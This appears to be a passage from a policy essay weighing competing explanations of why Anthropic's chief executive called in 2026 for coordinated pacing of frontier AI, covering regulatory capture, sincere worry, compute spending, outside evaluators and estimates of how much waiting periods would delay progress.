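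A less flattering explanation is self-interest, which fits Amodei's position in 2026 better than his position in 2023. Dave Karpf (2026), a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race by September 2026. A company in the lead gains if everyone slows down together, because it stays ahead. In 2023, however, Anthropic was behind OpenAI, and that year's letter asked for a halt only to models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, which might have let Anthropic catch up.

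### Four readings of motive

Commentators have offered several explanations of why the company leaders spoke up. Each one predicts something different about what the leaders would ask for and do:

| Reading | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Regulatory capture | Rules that the leading companies already meet, or that cost their rivals more |
| Sales promotion | Loud warnings before a share sale, and no limits that would delay products |
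| Sincere worry and a wish to win | Support for limits that bind everyone, little slowing alone, and heavy spending on computing |
| Sincere worry alone | Support for effective limits even if they cost the company its lead |

Wei, Ezell and colleagues point out in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that taking part in policymaking isn't in itself capture. But Karpf thinks the September proposals all benefit Anthropic. He says Amodei wants the government to require practices Anthropic already follows, and he expects Amodei to revise any proposal that gets in the company's way.

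Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, makes a broader charge in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She says that AI companies have asked for immunity from the laws against collusion, a regulator that deals only with AI, and a federal law that overrides state laws. Amodei did write that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Pacing would require competitors to agree to hold back their best products, which is what a cartel does, so the request for an exemption fits both capture and sincere worry. The details of the exemption would help to tell them apart, since one that covers only the speed of frontier training, with a public body supervising the agreement, would be hard to use for fixing prices.

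Alex Tabarrok, an economist who shares a blog with Tyler Cowen, replied that the standard model of regulatory capture doesn't apply here, and Cowen agrees. Timothy Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, also rejects the term but still criticizes the companies. He argues that big business doesn't need to capture these regulations because it created them, and he calls the result "regulatory robbery". The dispute is partly about terminology, because a company that helps write the rules at the start can get the benefits of capture without any agency having to change sides.

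Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture in an exchange on X, where he called it a false choice to say that AI must either be regulated into the hands of a chosen few or distributed widely. According to Lawfare, he has also repeatedly said that rules should spare smaller companies behind the frontier. This counts against the simplest version of capture, in which paperwork drives out start-ups, but not against a version aimed at the three or four rivals that matter to Anthropic. His November principles are stronger evidence against capture because they would let the government block a frontier company from releasing a model, or even from training it or using it internally. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would be taking a large risk by offering the government that power over itself.

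A simpler reading is that the warnings are sales promotion, since customers may assume that a model capable of destroying humanity can also handle routine work such as accounting. A related suggestion is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as plagiarism. The timing of Amodei's essay, ten weeks before the share sale, looks suspicious, but asking for limits on the product's improvement was a strange way to advertise it to investors who were about to buy in.

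In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, Tyler Cowen (2026) thinks the leaders mean what they say about safety but worry even more about losing. Drawing on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose, he argues that Amodei, Altman and Musk each believe the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI. Each therefore sees winning as a service to the world, which gives him both selfish and altruistic reasons to try to win. Cowen thinks money matters less to them because they already have plenty.

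Amodei's account of his strategy comes close to this. In the November essay he says Anthropic improves the whole industry by setting an example that others copy, and that this works better if the company is in the lead. He admits that leading also speeds up the field. Someone who believes in this strategy has a respectable reason to do whatever keeps the company ahead, which makes it very hard to notice if the reason is an excuse.

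Goertzel is more interested in how people fail to notice their own self-interest. He thinks sincere worry is "thoroughly tangled up" with self-interest, and that people explain their actions in whatever way supports their self-image. He includes himself in this. His view is close to what psychologists call motivated reasoning, but he supports it with evolutionary theory and Freud, which would explain any behaviour by Amodei equally well, including a refusal to slow down.

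The most generous reading is that Amodei is moved by sincere worry alone. He could still keep building, without any wish to win for its own sake, if he believes that careless competitors would take Anthropic's place. This reading would differ visibly from Cowen's only if a more trustworthy company or a strict public limit could guard against those competitors just as well, because someone moved by worry alone would then be content to lose.

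### Alexander's three tests

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, says that stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture are "clearly false". He tests them by asking whether experts outside the AI companies are also worried, whether the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and whether the supposed plots would benefit the companies.

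Many outsiders are worried about AI. Alexander cites Grace's 2024 survey, in which more than half of the researchers surveyed gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, and several people who left AI companies to warn the public. He writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton had worked at Google until 2023. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried.

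This test rules out the idea that the companies invented the danger to sell products. It is much weaker evidence about pacing, because a researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe might still think that slowing down is pointless or that the companies' plan is bad. The survey that Sandle reported is more relevant because a majority favored slowing or stopping, but it doesn't show whether those researchers prefer Amodei's version or a stricter one.

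The second test gives better evidence, at least for Amodei. Alexander links to a 62-page debate from October 2013 in which Amodei discussed the risk of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Amodei had no job in the technology industry at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which developers would neglect safety. He hoped they could be made to cooperate.

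He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who presented OpenAI's executives with a plan for avoiding such a race. Under the plan, AI developers would form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. The plan resembles the second and third steps of Amodei's 2026 proposal, so he knew of the idea of coordination before Anthropic took the lead.

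He was worried about AI eight years before Anthropic was founded in 2021, so his shares in the company can't have caused that worry. They could still have influenced when he called for a slowdown. A person can believe for 13 years that AI is dangerous and still find the case for slowing down more persuasive in the year his company moves ahead. Anthropic was also founded by people who were already worried about AI. This selection effect may explain why its leaders sound alarmed, but it wouldn't explain why they asked for a slowdown in September instead of the previous March.

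Musk's history shows that early worry about AI is weak evidence about a person's motives. Goertzel recalls that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* alarmed Musk in 2014, and that Musk then set out to build such AI himself and control as much of it as he could. Musk's worry came early and may have been sincere, but it led him to join the race to build AI.

Alexander's third argument is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". That depends on which law the warning makes more likely. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and its chief executive's warning raises the chance of a new law by five percentage points. If the law would cut the company's value by 20%, the warning costs shareholders an expected $10 billion, and the publicity would have to be worth more than that. But if the law would hold rivals back and raise the company's value by 10%, the warning gains shareholders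 an expected $5 billion.

The third test therefore gives good evidence against the sales promotion explanation but little against capture. The fall in AI stocks after the September essay suggests that investors thought a slowdown would hurt the industry, but it doesn't show how they thought it would affect Anthropic, whose shares weren't yet publicly traded. The test also gives no evidence against motivated reasoning, which doesn't require a deliberate plan.

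### What the companies did

Cowen advises watching spending on computing, which he says continued and even intensified during the talk of a pause. Anthropic's figures support him. Its filing in early November disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). But some of those contracts may predate the September essay, and customers would need a lot of computing even if new models came out more slowly.

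Heavy spending also has more than one possible explanation. Cowen is right that a theory has to account for it, but sincere worry can explain it as well as rivalry does. Connor Martin, in the interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither side will slow down without some assurance about the other. Suppose two companies each value the outcome at 8 if both slow down and at 4 if both race. If only one slows, it gets 2 and its rival gets 10. Whatever the other does, each company does better by racing (10 instead of 8, or 4 instead of 2), yet both would prefer a binding law that slows them both. Even a company that sincerely wanted a slowdown would therefore keep buying computing power until such a law passed.

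Anthropic did take some steps alone. By the end of November it had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get roughly the same access as employees. Karpf doubts that they can stay independent. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept them only because the government requires it. He also asks who will pay the evaluators, arguing that if they earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Amodei named METR as an example, and Karpf quotes another writer's complaint that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

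The commitment is still some evidence, despite these good objections to relying on the evaluators, because a company with something to hide would be more reluctant to let outsiders in, even outsiders it could later dismiss. How much it reveals about Anthropic depends on whether the evaluators may publish their findings without the company's consent. In November Amodei asked for a law requiring every frontier company to admit outside evaluators, which would partly answer Karpf's point about banks.

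The company's other steps slow it somewhat, so it is easier to judge how large they are. Lifland, who wants a pause, estimates how long various measures would delay two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. One measure is a waiting period during which a company may not use a much more capable new model to help build its successors.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
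|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every company, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying as an experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates assume that the rules apply throughout the period of fastest progress, which Lifland calls a generous assumption for the longer waiting period. Lifland also looked at a six-week delay to one run of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. That delay would hold back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

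Amodei said in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On Lifland's figures, the waiting period Amodei wants in law would add only two to five months. His other principles might add more, since they include the power to block dangerous models. Still, the shortfall left by his most specific measure is a better reason for doubt than his wealth is.

Lifland mainly objects that the whole proposal is too weak. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he seems to expect most of that reduction to come from action within the United States. But the American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown Lifland thinks necessary, so an international agreement would probably be needed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well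 if everyone does their job. Readers have only Amodei's word for this, so his stake matters more here than for the waiting period, whose effect other people can model.

The two also disagree about what to limit. Lifland favours a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, while Amodei prefers to block models that cross a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. A cap would directly restrict part of the spending that Cowen tells people to watch. Thresholds leave a company freer to keep investing, though there are respectable arguments for them.

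Karpf notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public, whereas Altman announced a delay to OpenAI's share sale. The delay is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it looks, because it doesn't by itself slow any research, and it may have suited OpenAI to wait, since AI stocks were falling and Anthropic was doing better. Karpf believes in Amodei's sincerity and not in Altman's, despite the delay.

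Anthropic's share sale gave Amodei a large stake in how investors felt between September and November. He published the general appeal before the sale and the detailed principles 11 days after it. If he had been thinking only of the share price, he would have kept quiet until the shares were sold. Publishing the details later would make sense if he thought they might frighten investors, but also if he needed two months to write them.

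Money may not be his strongest stake. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares and can do so while keeping control of most company votes, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). This fits Cowen's view that they care more about who controls powerful AI than about getting richer, an interest that a disclosure form covering only money would not reveal.

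Coxon gave up unvested shares in Anthropic, as Axios reported, and Hubinger publicly agreed with a damaging criticism of Anthropic, his employer. Speaking out probably hurt each of them more than it hurt Amodei. Their statements support Amodei's account of the danger, but they also make it harder for him to claim that Anthropic was already handling it well, since Coxon's complaint was about how the company behaved. As paddo argues, Amodei and Coxon disagree more about what to do than about the facts.

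### The critics' own stakes

The people who distrust Amodei also have interests of their own, and most of them reached conclusions that fit what they already believed. Karpf says he has argued for years that profit shapes how new technologies develop. Cowen favours a competitive market in which several companies roughly tie for first place, and describes the race as ordinary competition with unusually high stakes. Goertzel has worked on human-level AI since before the field had a name, so a slowdown could hold back his life's work. Alexander, on the other side, helped to write *AI 2027*, and his standing would suffer if AI safety turned out to be a corporate invention.

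Lifland's organization gains attention when people are alarmed, so it isn't surprising that it finds the proposal too weak. The White House has a stake in AI investment because voters would blame the government for a slump. That investment could amount to as much as 2.5% of the American economy next year, according to a projection that Martin cites. Chinese officials who call the essay fearmongering have reason to resent Amodei, its author, because he wants to keep American export controls on advanced chips.

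The accusation of capture can itself serve an industry. A post on the forum LessWrong uses the term *reverse regulatory capture* for cases where companies raise fears of capture to stop regulation altogether. An investor who would lose money from pacing can use Karpf's or Teachout's arguments without sharing their aims. But someone can distrust the companies and still support regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, the journalist Timothy Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but he also doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

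The critics' stakes matter most for their claims about what Amodei is thinking, which nobody else can observe. Karpf's question about who pays the evaluators has an answer regardless of his opinion of technology executives, and others can rerun Lifland's estimates with different assumptions.

### Facts that would narrow the question

The tests make it unlikely that company leaders made up the danger, and fairly unlikely that Amodei called for a slowdown to promote a share sale. He could be worried and determined to win, or worried but unwilling to slow down alone, and these possibilities are harder to tell apart. Either motive could lead him to favor rules that suit Anthropic a little too much. An adviser can therefore take his alarm as sincere but treat his choice of remedy with more caution. His call shouldn't get the full weight of a statement against interest, because he says coordinated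 pacing wouldn't sacrifice companies' commercial advantage.

Several of the missing facts could be obtained. Anthropic could publish its contract with the evaluators, including who pays them, who can dismiss them and whether they may publish without permission. It could also disclose how much computing capacity it has ordered since September 12, and how much of that is for training new models. Researchers can compare the conditions it set for slowing down in 2023 with those it set in 2026. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, they can also check whether the shares rise or fall relative to those of other AI companies when a pacing law becomes more likely. A rise would suggest that investors expect the law to favour Anthropic.

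Other evidence bears on the timing claim, whatever anyone's motives are. If researchers use Anthropic's 14-day waiting periods to find and fix problems they would otherwise have missed, that would support the claim that extra time is now useful. If nobody learns anything during those periods, the old question of what to do with the time will remain unanswered.

A senator could also ask Amodei whether he would support the same speed limit if OpenAI were a year ahead and the limit would keep it there. He might simply say yes. But Anthropic may well lose its lead at some point, and if he still asks for the same limits then, it will be much harder to argue that he timed his call to suit his company.
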